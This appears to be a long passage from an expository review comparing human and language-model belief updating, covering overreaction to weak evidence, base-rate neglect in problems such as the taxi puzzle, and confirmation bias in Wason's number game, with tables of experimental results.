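| Split of the decks | True weight (decibans) | Perceived weight | Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 51% | 52% |
| 55–45 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 55% | 56% |
| 64–36 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 64% | 64% |
| 75–25 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 75% | 72% |
| 90–10 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 90% | 83% |

In Grether's terms, c falls as the evidence gets stronger, so an experimenter will find conservatism when using only strong evidence and overreaction when using only weak evidence.

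The proposed explanation is that people can usually tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. It is therefore sensible for them to lean towards the strength that evidence usually has, which leads them to overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. As the explanation predicts, the distortion was larger among people whose answers varied more, who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning, or who had done fewer rounds. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers a related account, in which people start from what they expect from experience and adjust too little because they attend to only some features of the problem.

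When Augenblick and colleagues made the two decks identical, 96% of answers were exactly 50%. This is evidence against the explanation that people dislike answering "no change" and choose 52% as the nearest comfortable number above 50%. A second experiment, with another 500 people in 2024, used priors of a half, a third and a quarter and found the same pattern.

A single error of one percentage point hardly matters, but such errors matter more for someone who reads weak evidence all day, because their beliefs will keep swinging for little reason. In another part of the 2021 experiment, participants could buy cards before guessing, at 50 cents for the first. They bought too many cards when the evidence was weak and too few when it was strong. When the decks were split 57–43 or more evenly, the best choice was to buy none.

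The pattern also appears when nobody states any probabilities. The researchers asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win, then asked again after a basket. The fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence, and underreacted to one in the fourth, when it is strong evidence. In betting markets and in options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the implied probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far in the future. In the last two weeks before an option expired, its implied probabilities moved by about the right amount or too little.

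This holds only if people know which way the evidence points. When they don't, the theory predicts that they will shift their reaction towards zero, and so generally underreact.

### Forecasting a noisy series

The best-known laboratory evidence for overreaction comes from a different task. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, describe the original experiment, which Afrouzi and colleagues published in 2023. About 207 people, recruited online, each watched a series of numbers generated by this rule:

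next value = ρ × current value + random shock

The average shock is zero and its standard deviation is 20. The number ρ is the persistence of the series. If ρ is 0, each value is pure chance and the best forecast is always zero. If ρ is 1, the series has no tendency to return to zero, and the best forecast is the current value. Each participant was assigned a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, saw 40 past values on a graph, and then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds.

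This produces two forecasts of the same number, one made a round earlier than the other. The difference between them is the revision, which shows how the participant responded to the newest value. The forecast error is the actual value minus the later forecast. If people use the newest value properly, their revisions shouldn't predict their errors. The experimenters therefore fitted a line predicting errors from revisions. A negative slope indicates overreaction, because it means that people who raised their forecasts tended to end up too high.

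Suppose the persistence is 0.2 and the series has been at 0, so a participant's forecast for the round after next is also 0. The series then jumps to 50. The next value will average 0.2 × 50 = 10, so a correct forecaster raises the forecast from 0 to 10. Someone who behaves as if the persistence were 0.6 raises it to 30, which is a revision of +30 and an average error of 10 − 30 = −20. After a fall to −50, the same person's revision is −30 and the average error is +20. A line through these two points has a slope of −20/30, or about −0.67, which indicates overreaction. Someone who raises the forecast only to 5 after the jump has a revision of +5 and an average error of +5, for a slope of +1, which indicates underreaction.

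People overreacted most to the series with the least persistence, and least to the one that wandered freely. This looks like the pattern in the card experiment. When persistence is low, the newest value is weak evidence about the next one, and people treat it as if it meant something. (They recognised a worthless card because they could compare the decks. Nobody told them that the series was worthless, so they had to work it out from a graph.)

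However, the slope is a poor measure of how much someone overreacts. A forecaster who always predicts that the series will stay at its current value has a slope of −(1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the series' persistence. This slope rises from −0.5 at a persistence of 0 to 0 at a persistence of 1, so the same forecasting habit produces the steepest slope for the least persistent series. Random variation in the answers also pushes the slope down, because a forecast that happens to be too high makes the revision larger and the error more negative.

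### The same task on language models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the task on six models from 2023 and 2024 that could read graphs. They treated GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as large models, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash as their smaller versions, although OpenAI has not published the size of either GPT model. They generated 100 series for each of the six levels of persistence. Each model saw the first 40 values as an image, forecast the next two, saw the next value, and continued for five rounds with the whole conversation still in its context.

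They estimated each model's "perceived persistence", the value of ρ at which its forecasts would be correct, instead of relying on errors and revisions. If the current value is 50 and a model forecasts 30 for the next one, that forecast implies a persistence of 0.6. Random variation in the answers doesn't bias this measure, and its size is easy to interpret.

For forecasts one step ahead, the three large models' perceived persistence was close to the true persistence at every level. The three small models overestimated persistence, and did so more when it was low, as people do. So in this comparison, the weaker models were the ones that overreacted.

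In forecasts five steps ahead, the large models were again biased in the same direction as people. Their perceived persistence was well above the true value, especially for the least persistent series. But at this distance, perceived persistence makes small forecast errors look large. With a persistence of 0.4 and a current value of 50, the correct forecast is 0.4^5 × 50, or about 0.5. A model that forecasts 5 is off by 4.5, on a series whose random shocks have a standard deviation of 20. Its forecast is a tenth of the current value, and the fifth root of 0.1 is 0.63, so its perceived persistence is 0.63 instead of 0.4.

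In a third version, the researchers told the models the form of the rule that generated the series, but not the value of ρ. This made the large models' short-term forecasts worse, which is harder to explain. The same kind of information had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

In April 2026, Gao and colleagues repeated the task with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They gave it the past values as text and asked how much the series would change over the next two periods. They kept the original measure, the slope of errors on revisions, which was negative at all six levels of persistence and steepest when persistence was 0.

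They then tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they told the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor. In the other, they described extrapolation bias, the habit of assuming that recent trends will continue, and told the model to avoid it. Finally, they trained the model on about 30,000 examples in which the answer was the correct expected value. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

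| Forecaster | Slope at persistence 0 | Slope at persistence 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −0.456 | −0.260 |
| Qwen3-32B, told to be a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 |
| Qwen3-32B, warned about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.073 | −0.027 |
| Always predicts no change (calculated) | −0.5 | 0 |

The last row is a reason to interpret the first cautiously. "No change" is an easy answer when the model is asked to predict changes, and at a persistence of 0 Qwen's slope is close to what that answer would produce. But this can't fully explain Qwen's results, because always predicting no change would give a slope of 0 at a persistence of 1, and Qwen's was −0.260. At that persistence the best forecast is the current value, so Qwen must have been either extending the latest movement or varying its answers for no good reason, but the slope alone doesn't show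 which.

After training, the slopes were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test used new series, so the model had not memorised the answers, but they came from the same rule, with the same six levels of persistence and size of shock. The result shows that a few hundred dollars of training can correct a known bias in a known task, but not that the model would now weigh a witness statement any better. Donnell and DuCharme's trained participants, after all, overshot once the problem changed.

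A second test used real share prices. Qwen3-32B saw twelve months of returns for a company in the S&P 500, without its name or the dates, and forecast the next month's return. If the latest month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the forecast was 3.9 points higher. Telling the model to be a rational investor raised this to 4.3 points, and the warning about extrapolation cut it to 2.3. The researchers then trained the model on actual share returns from 2001 to 2011. In the test period, from 2016 to 2024, a return 10 points higher now lowered its forecast by 1.2 points. The model had learned that high returns tend to be followed by lower ones. These figures don't measure how accurate the forecasts became, and next month's return is mostly noise for any forecaster.

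### Revising a forecast after news

Unlike a number in a series, a headline has to be interpreted before anyone can decide how much it matters. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared models' reactions to news with those of people on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. They used yes-or-no questions with at least 100 individual forecasts. To find news that might have changed people's minds, they took users' comments on these questions, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the article most similar to it. This produced 1,613 question-news pairs.

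The six models were small. Three had 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters and had been trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The other three were ordinary models of the same sizes. Each model gave a probability on the date the question opened and another on the date of the news, this time with the headline in the prompt. The reference was the change in the community's probability over the same period.

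Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often moved in the right direction but by far too little. Their results give weaker support for the claim about direction. They sorted each change into up, down or no change, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The models' stated probabilities matched the community's direction in 22% to 35% of cases. When the researchers instead asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy rose from 34% to 49%. So the model could partly tell which way the news should move the forecast, but its stated probabilities failed to reflect much of this.

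The conclusion about size is weaker than it first appears, for reasons that have little to do with the models:

- The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, with a description for each whole number. The paper's own example of a sensible update, from 60% to 65%, falls between two points on that scale.
- The community had seen everything published since the question opened. The model saw one headline, and someone who has read one headline should usually move less than someone who has read them all.
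- The main measures of size square the gap between the model's change and the community's. A squared gap is just as large when the model moves too far as when it doesn't move far enough.

The researchers did test the second of these, by giving the reasoning models every news item so far instead of only the latest. The two larger models then agreed with the community less often and became more likely to report movement when the community had not moved. Showing the models the community's forecast didn't help either. These models handled news badly, but it is still unclear how much of the failure was underreaction.

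Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested whether news improves the forecasts of stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They took 150 prediction-market questions about events between January and July 2025, with 25 in each of six categories. Each model answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The table sums the four models' results, giving 100 answers in each category.

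| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| All | 382 of 600 | 373 of 600 |

Overall, the news made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT-5 was the only one of the four models to improve, from 94 to 99 correct answers out of 150. Each category had 25 questions, so one question is worth four percentage points, and a single model's swings within a category could easily be luck. A few swings were large, though. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment, and GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance.

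The probabilities in this study are less reliable than the yes-or-no answers. The prompt called for an answer and a confidence, and the models seem to have used "confidence" in two ways. One "no" came with 0.34, apparently the probability of "yes", while another came with 0.85, apparently the confidence in "no". This may be why GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%.

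Karkar and Chopra also read the models' explanations to see how news had turned correct answers into wrong ones. One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, a model answered no and gave 0.34, explaining that the index was near a level it had had trouble passing and that little time was left. After reading about record highs and optimistic analysts, it answered yes and gave 0.54. If both numbers are probabilities of "yes", the headlines moved it by 3.6 decibans, which is a lot for a few days of market commentary that traders had already read. In another case, a model correctly doubted that tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June, but expected them to be after reading headlines that described a rise to 150% as likely.

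In a third failure, a model misjudged what the evidence was about, rather than how strong it was. Asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, the model first assumed, correctly, that MATS was an academic programme. Its search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and it changed its answer to fit them.

These are selected failures, so they say little about how often models overreact. The first two do resemble what people do with weak evidence.

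### Why do the studies disagree?

The results on models conflict. Imran and colleagues found that every model they tested updated too little, and Yuan and colleagues reported the same for news. Qwen3-32B and the small models tested by Bini and colleagues overreacted to a series of numbers. Every model in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* also overreacted, on every dataset. Differences in the strength of the evidence, the form of the task and the age of the models could each explain some of the conflict.

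The strength of the evidence explains part of this pattern well. Qwen overreacted most when the newest value carried the least information, as people do, and so did the small models in the graph version. The S&P 500 headline results fit too. Weak evidence should cause overreaction only in someone who knows which way it points. The small models that ignored news on Metaculus got the direction right less than half the time, even when asked directly, so Augenblick and colleagues would expect a muted response from them even though most headlines are weak evidence.

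Other studies suggest that how far a model moves depends on the direction of the evidence as well as its strength. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that received advice moved 2.58 times as far as it should have when the advice opposed its answer, but only about 1.1 times as far when the advice agreed. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026) reports a similar imbalance in medicine. Models estimated a patient's risk after receiving subtle, moderate or strong evidence that the patient was getting better or worse, and bad news moved their estimates more than matching good news at all three strengths.

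Some of that difference arises because a low risk has more room to rise than to fall. A patient whose risk is 10% can go up 90 points but down only 10. The researchers therefore also measured each change as a share of the room available. This accounted for part of the asymmetry with subtle evidence, but not with moderate or strong evidence. With strong evidence, the bad news produced the larger proportional change in 67% of cases and the good news in 27%. A doctor might defend such caution when deciding what to do, since missing a deterioration can be worse than a false alarm, but it is harder to defend in a probability estimate.

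The form of the task matters at least as much. In an investment experiment from May 2026, *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) found that models' stated probabilities stayed close to the Bayesian answer, even when an irrelevant cheerful picture made them 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the risky asset. Inferring the models' beliefs from their choices would therefore have shown an overreaction to pictures that was almost absent from their stated probabilities.

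Two ways of asking a model for the same quantity can give different results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that needs a weight for each new piece of evidence. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gave inflated weights, often with the wrong sign. A better method was to have the model rate from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, do the same for if it were not, and let a program compare the two scores. A researcher using the first method would conclude that the model overreacts to evidence and often updates in the wrong direction.

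The age of the models explains the least, since GPT-4 and its contemporaries made nearly correct short forecasts while Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, did not. But Qwen is also probably much smaller, it read numbers instead of a graph and forecast changes instead of levels, and Gao and colleagues used a different measure. Nobody seems to have run the two versions side by side, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

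Models differ in how far they move on the same evidence, so a single answer for all of them would average over large differences. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared how people and models changed their ratings of headlines. All the models tended to move more where people moved more, with correlations of 0.86 for GPT 5.2, 0.85 for Google's Gemma and 0.72 for Meta's Llama. GPT 5.2 moved about as far as people did, Gemma moved less, and Llama moved more. These comparisons don't show how far the models should have moved, since people may also have moved too little or too much. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found a threefold difference between the models that moved most and least on biological evidence.

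The obvious way to test the role of strength is to repeat the card experiment on models, using evidence of many strengths with a known correct answer for each. As of December 2026, no study appears to have done this. The clinical study varied strength but had no Bayesian answer for comparison. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gave models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, strong and weak evidence about a defendant and found that the large models roughly followed Bayes' rule. But the evidence came in sequence and the models reacted to its order, so the effect of strength alone is hard to isolate.

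Existing data might help, because an average can hide overreaction to weak evidence. The people in the card experiment overreacted to weak cards, yet a straight line fitted to their updates across all sixteen strengths would have a slope below 1, because the strong cards affect the slope most. The slopes below 1 that Imran and colleagues found could therefore hide the same overreaction in models. Sorting their 6,460 comparisons by strength of evidence would be an easy first check, but not a decisive one, because random error in the measured likelihood ratios could produce the same pattern in a model that updated correctly. Decks with stated proportions avoid that problem, provided that the story and the numbers are new to the model.

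## Do models neglect base rates?

Prior odds are rarely even outside the laboratory, but the card experiment and most of the bag experiments start from even odds, so neglecting the prior causes no error in them.

### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky told participants that psychologists had interviewed and written short descriptions of 100 men, all engineers or lawyers. Some participants heard that 70 were engineers and 30 lawyers, and the others heard the reverse. All read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man described was an engineer.

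A given description is equally strong evidence for both groups. The prior odds are 7 to 3 in one group and 3 to 7 in the other, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of about 5.4. If the group with few engineers puts the probability that the person described is an engineer at 50%, the group with many should put it at 84%. The actual averages were 50% for the group with few engineers and 55% for the group with many.

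The participants understood the base rates and answered 70% or 30% when they knew nothing about a man. But a description that fitted both professions equally well (married, able, popular with colleagues) moved both groups to 50%. Such a description has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed their answers.

Their taxi problem is better known. A taxi hits someone at night and drives away. In this city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and a test under the same conditions shows that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the taxi was blue?

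The most common answer is 80%. The correct answer is 41%:

posterior odds = (0.80 / 0.20) × (15 / 85) = 12 / 17

In decibans, the witness provides 6.0 in favour of blue, which is too little to overcome a prior of 7.5 against it.

People solve such problems more often when they get the figures as counts of cases. Suppose the witness sees 100 of the city's taxis, 15 blue and 85 green. The witness correctly calls 12 of the blue ones blue and wrongly calls 17 of the green ones blue. Of these 29 reports of a blue taxi, 12 are right.

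The counts also show that the 80% is 12/15, the share of blue taxis that the witness calls blue, but the question asks for 12/29, the share of "blue" reports that are right. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, explains that in general the two fractions have the same numerator and differ only in which base rate divides it, here the number of blue taxis or the number of "blue" reports. Doctors make this mistake when they confuse how often a test detects a disease with how often a positive result means the patient has it.

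In Grether's terms, someone who answers 80% is an extreme case, with a c of 1 and a d of 0, so the prior has no influence. With Benjamin's pooled d of 0.60 and the same c, the answer would be 59%. The median answer also fell to about 60% when Kahneman and Tversky changed the story to say that the city had equal numbers of green and blue taxis but that green ones were involved in 85% of the accidents. As Shavit notes, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler disputed in 1996 that base-rate neglect is universal, and Stengård and colleagues later tested it on a much wider range of problems than the usual ones with low base rates.

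### Famous puzzles are a weak test

A model that answers 41% to the taxi problem may have reasoned well, or it may have remembered the answer from its training data.

Bini and colleagues tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024 on psychologists' original questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. The researchers suggest that more training data and greater capacity help a model identify the statistically correct answer, but both would also help it memorize published solutions. They test for base-rate neglect with the Linda question, which describes a woman who sounds like a feminist and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. A model can answer correctly without using a base rate, because feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank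 tellers.

Changing the numbers in the taxi problem helps only a little to rule out memorisation. If 30% of the taxis are blue and the witness is right 90% of the time, the answer is 79%. A model that has memorised "41%" will fail, but one that recognises the puzzle can still pass by putting the new numbers into the standard formula. A better test would change what the numbers mean. Suppose police records show that 80% of the witness's past reports of a blue taxi in the same city were right. That figure already takes the scarcity of blue taxis into account, so the answer is 80%, and a model that applies the standard formula will get it wrong.

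As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dedicated study of base-rate puzzles altered or disguised in this way. The closest is probably *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Its judgement questions came from a collection of 30,000 scenarios about base rates, anchoring (being pulled towards an irrelevant number), sunk costs and attachment to the status quo. Each scenario was written with and without a trigger for the bias. The trigger shifted the average answer by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen, and prompts meant to counteract the biases slightly reduced accuracy. These figures pool all four biases, so they don't show how much of the shift was base-rate neglect, and large shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the averages.

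There is better evidence that newer models avoid some other classic errors, even on questions that aren't in textbooks. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reused an experiment in which Americans estimated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances in various states just before the 2020 election. In November 2025, the researchers had GPT-5 play each of 553 participants, with the same age, gender, education and home state, and answer the same 78 questions. They asked it for quick, intuitive estimates and told it to answer as if the result were unknown.

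| Error | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated more probable than A or than B | 58.5% of judgements | 18.8% of judgements |
| Share of those errors in which "A and B" beat both A and B | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated less probable than A or than B | 57.5% of judgements | 18.7% of judgements |
| Average gap between 100% and the two candidates' combined chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

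The last row is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so after giving Biden 40% in Ohio, it could subtract that from 100 to answer the question about Trump. The low rates of the other errors are harder to dismiss. GPT-5 also gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so it wasn't just repeating the election result.

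Still, one in five judgements broke a basic rule of probability, and none of the questions tested the use of base rates. Imannezhad and colleagues also say it remains unclear whether earlier models succeeded because they were really competent with probability or because they avoided particular well-known traps.

### Surgeons, pilots and certainty

Vitali and Banaji's August 2026 study looks like a more natural test, because the models had to supply the base rates themselves. It included five experiments with more than 5,000 trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models came close to human accuracy in the doctor-and-nurse task. The median prior that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude.

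But because the models almost always answered that no nurses perform surgery, the correct posterior was 100%, whatever the prior. The same thing happened in an experiment with a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had spoken to air traffic control. In 99.0% of GPT-4o's responses and 95.6% of Claude's, the model's own figures gave an infinite likelihood ratio.

A task like this can't measure base-rate neglect. Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that the woman is the pilot, and that pilots are 50 times as likely as flight attendants to speak to air traffic control. If she spoke to air traffic control, the correct posterior is 93%, while a model that ignored the prior would give 98%, a small but measurable difference. If flight attendants never spoke to air traffic control, the ratio would be infinite and both answers would be 100%. The results therefore show that GPT-4o and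 Claude recognised strong evidence and that their answers were sometimes less certain than their own figures implied, but not how much weight either model gave to its prior.

The study's title, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, refers to how the models then rated someone else's judgement. After the pilot task and some unrelated questions, they read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this judgement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. Median ratings were between 3 and 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. In a related experiment with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who thought both were equally likely. GPT-4o gave about the same amount to each.

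Vitali and Banaji see hypocrisy here because the models had just used gender to estimate who was the pilot, but their own data weaken the charge. If nurses never perform surgery, as the same models almost always answered in the first experiment, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, so "equally likely" is the right answer and Person X deserves a low rating for accuracy. This defence doesn't apply to the many people in the original study who thought that some nurses do perform surgery.

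The models may still neglect base rates. They also condemned Person X for saying that a man who carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who did the same, and for similar judgements about firefighters and construction workers. Carving a pig hardly proves that someone is a butcher, so base rates should still matter. People were more lenient in these cases, and didn't significantly condemn the judgement about construction workers. Repeating the experiment with evidence that the models themselves consider inconclusive would make it much easier to tell whether they neglect base rates.

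### When a base rate goes missing

A model may give a poor answer because it ignored a base rate stated in the prompt, because it had no good base rate to start with, or because it stopped using one once evidence filled the context. All three can look like neglect, but they call for different remedies. For example, making a model write out the calculation may help it use a base rate it has ignored, but can't supply a missing one.

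Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models can ignore a stated base rate. They told small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, what percentage of the time a coin lands on heads, then measured the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" for a flip. Models not trained to follow instructions gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Those that were did somewhat better, especially for coins that always or never landed on heads.

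The models also lacked a good base rate of their own. When the prompt gave no information about the coin, every model favoured heads, some of them strongly. Showing the models example flips brought their probabilities closer to the coin's true bias than stating the bias as a percentage did. Three flips were enough to make a noticeable difference, although even a hundred didn't close the gap entirely. In the Pythia family, larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

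Poker is a harder case, in which nobody states the base rate. A player who holds two cards faces an opponent with one of 1,225 possible hands, most of them weak. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs in two-player games with two calculations, one based on the cards alone and one that also accounted for the opponent's actions. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

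Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect. But the model may equally not have learned how common trash hands are, since writing about poker is probably mostly about hands worth playing. One way to check is to ask the model, before any betting, what share of hands are trash. If it answers about two thirds, it has learned the base rate but fails to use it.

The model responded no better to betting. Its updates were three to six times too large and almost uncorrelated with the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). It seems to have updated its beliefs by a similar amount whatever the opponent did.

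The model's stated beliefs may also understate the information it had, as they often did when Sobotka and colleagues probed the same model in games that included a simplified form of poker. But newer models seem to have the problem too. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.3, reports a clear improvement in play, but the models still didn't seem to consider which hands they and their opponents could hold. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with the very best hands, so an alert opponent could infer its cards from its bets. This conclusion is based on how the models played, though, not on probabilities they stated.

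Research questions may have no agreed base rate, unlike poker, where anyone can compute the right one. EDB-Bio, a test of how models weigh biological evidence, assumes a base rate of 50%.

The coin experiment also hints at a different problem, that models may drop their priors. Gupta and colleagues showed the models sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating didn't match the models' probabilities well. The fit improved when the researchers multiplied the weight of the prior and all earlier flips by a discount factor after each flip. For Llama-3.1-8B the best factor was 0.88, which leaves the prior with 28% of its original weight after ten flips. For the version trained to follow instructions it was 0.47, which leaves less than a thousandth. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to bad priors rather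 than bad updating, but discounting this steep is also an updating error unless the model has reason to suspect that the coin will change.

*AutoDiscovery* reports a larger loss in a test of whether GPT-4o could combine its prior with new evidence unaided. The model initially gave a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it was shown 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its probability fell to 0.51. Combining the prior and the evidence with a formula instead gave 0.74.

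If the fifty facts cancel out, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.96, so neither figure is right. GPT-4o's answer implies a d of about 0.01, which means it kept almost none of its prior. The formula counts the model's answers before and after the evidence as equal numbers of votes, so it gives roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.51, which implies a d of about 0.33. The researchers contrast GPT-4o's behaviour with people's tendency to cling to their beliefs, but Kahneman and Tversky's participants did much the same as GPT-4o when they answered 50% after reading a worthless description.

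Whether the facts cancel out depends on how they were chosen. If health strongly predicts lifespan, most facts on the subject should support the claim. Suppose 80% of facts would support the claim if it were true and 50% if it were false. An even split among fifty randomly chosen facts would then be evidence against the claim by a factor of about 70,000, and even 0.51 would be far too high. Here the researchers chose the facts and made the numbers equal, so the split is not evidence about health either way. The prompt would have to make that clear before anyone could treat 0.96 as the only reasonable answer.

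The starting figure is also doubtful because it is a count of repeated answers. The researchers warn that a model with a belief of 0.75 may say "true" more than 75% of the time, and they have since replaced the two options with five, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The test also used only one claim and one model, which is now old.

Even so, a system can guard against this failure with little extra work. It can record the model's probability before showing it any evidence, ask separately how strong the evidence is, and have a program do the multiplication. That would be especially useful where the base rate is very low, as when a model searches another system's work for rare faults and most of its alarms may be false. However, the program can't correct a wrong prior. If the model estimates that 17% of poker hands are trash, the calculation will still start from 17%.

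## Do models favour evidence for what they already believe?

Confirmation bias gives a prior belief too much influence, the opposite error to neglecting a base rate. According to Huang and colleagues, the psychologist Joshua Klayman distinguished three forms of it: testing cases where a hypothesis predicts success, interpreting ambiguous evidence in its favour, and selectively remembering what supports it.

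Choosing bad tests and weighing evidence unfairly can occur separately. A model could choose tests that can't disprove its belief and still interpret every result correctly. Another could read balanced evidence and discount the half that contradicts its first answer. Choosing bad tests matters most for agents that run their own experiments, while unfair weighing matters for any model that has already formed a view, such as a judge that has seen an earlier verdict.

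### Wason's number game

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them the numbers fitted a hidden rule. To find the rule, people proposed other triples and heard whether each fitted. They could announce a rule whenever they liked and keep trying if it was wrong.

Suppose the player suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 100, 102, 104. Each triple gets a "yes", so the player announces the rule and is wrong, because the real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that fits the player's rule also fits the real one, so no test of this kind could have revealed the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed it, because the player would have expected a "no" and heard a "yes".

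Both rules predict with certainty that 8, 10, 12 will fit, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the answer "yes" doesn't favour either one. It does rule out other possibilities, such as "numbers below ten". But a player who becomes surer that the numbers must be even has chosen a poor test and also misread the evidence.

Six of the 29 people were right at their first announcement, and 21 were eventually right. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) also report in *Failing to Falsify* that people who were right first time made an average of 1.79 tests that contradicted their current hypothesis for each test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

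Psychologists long took this as plain irrationality. In 1987 Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied that a positive test, meaning one that fits the player's own hypothesis, fails here only because the real rule is broader than most people's first guess. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, go through the possible cases. For a player who suspects "even numbers going up by two", they look like this:

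| Real rule | The player's hypothesis is | Test that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| any increasing numbers | too narrow | only a triple outside it: 1, 2, 3 fits |
| even numbers going up by two, all below 50 | too broad | only a triple inside it: 100, 102, 104 doesn't fit |
| any numbers below 50 | partly right | either kind: 100, 102, 104 doesn't fit, and 7, 3, 9 does |

Positive tests are also more efficient when what is being explained is rare. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and we hypothesize that they are exactly the 1% who carry a certain gene, but only half the carriers are ill. Examining a carrier will refute the hypothesis half the time, while examining a non-carrier will refute it about once in 200 tries. So preferring positive tests is a fault only when the hypothesis is probably too narrow, and measuring that fault in models requires a game in which the hypothesis is likely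 to be too narrow.

### Models as players

Jhaveri and colleagues had models play a 45-turn version in April 2026. On each turn, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether it fitted the hidden rule. The rules were new, so remembering Wason's answer didn't help. One game began with −9, 55, −71, which fits at least four possible rules: all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one is a multiple of three. The researchers turned each guess into a short program to check whether the model's next triple fitted it. Each model played 80 games.

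| Model | Games in which it found the rule | Contradicting tests per fitting test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 35% | 0.32 |
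| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 50% | 0.36 |
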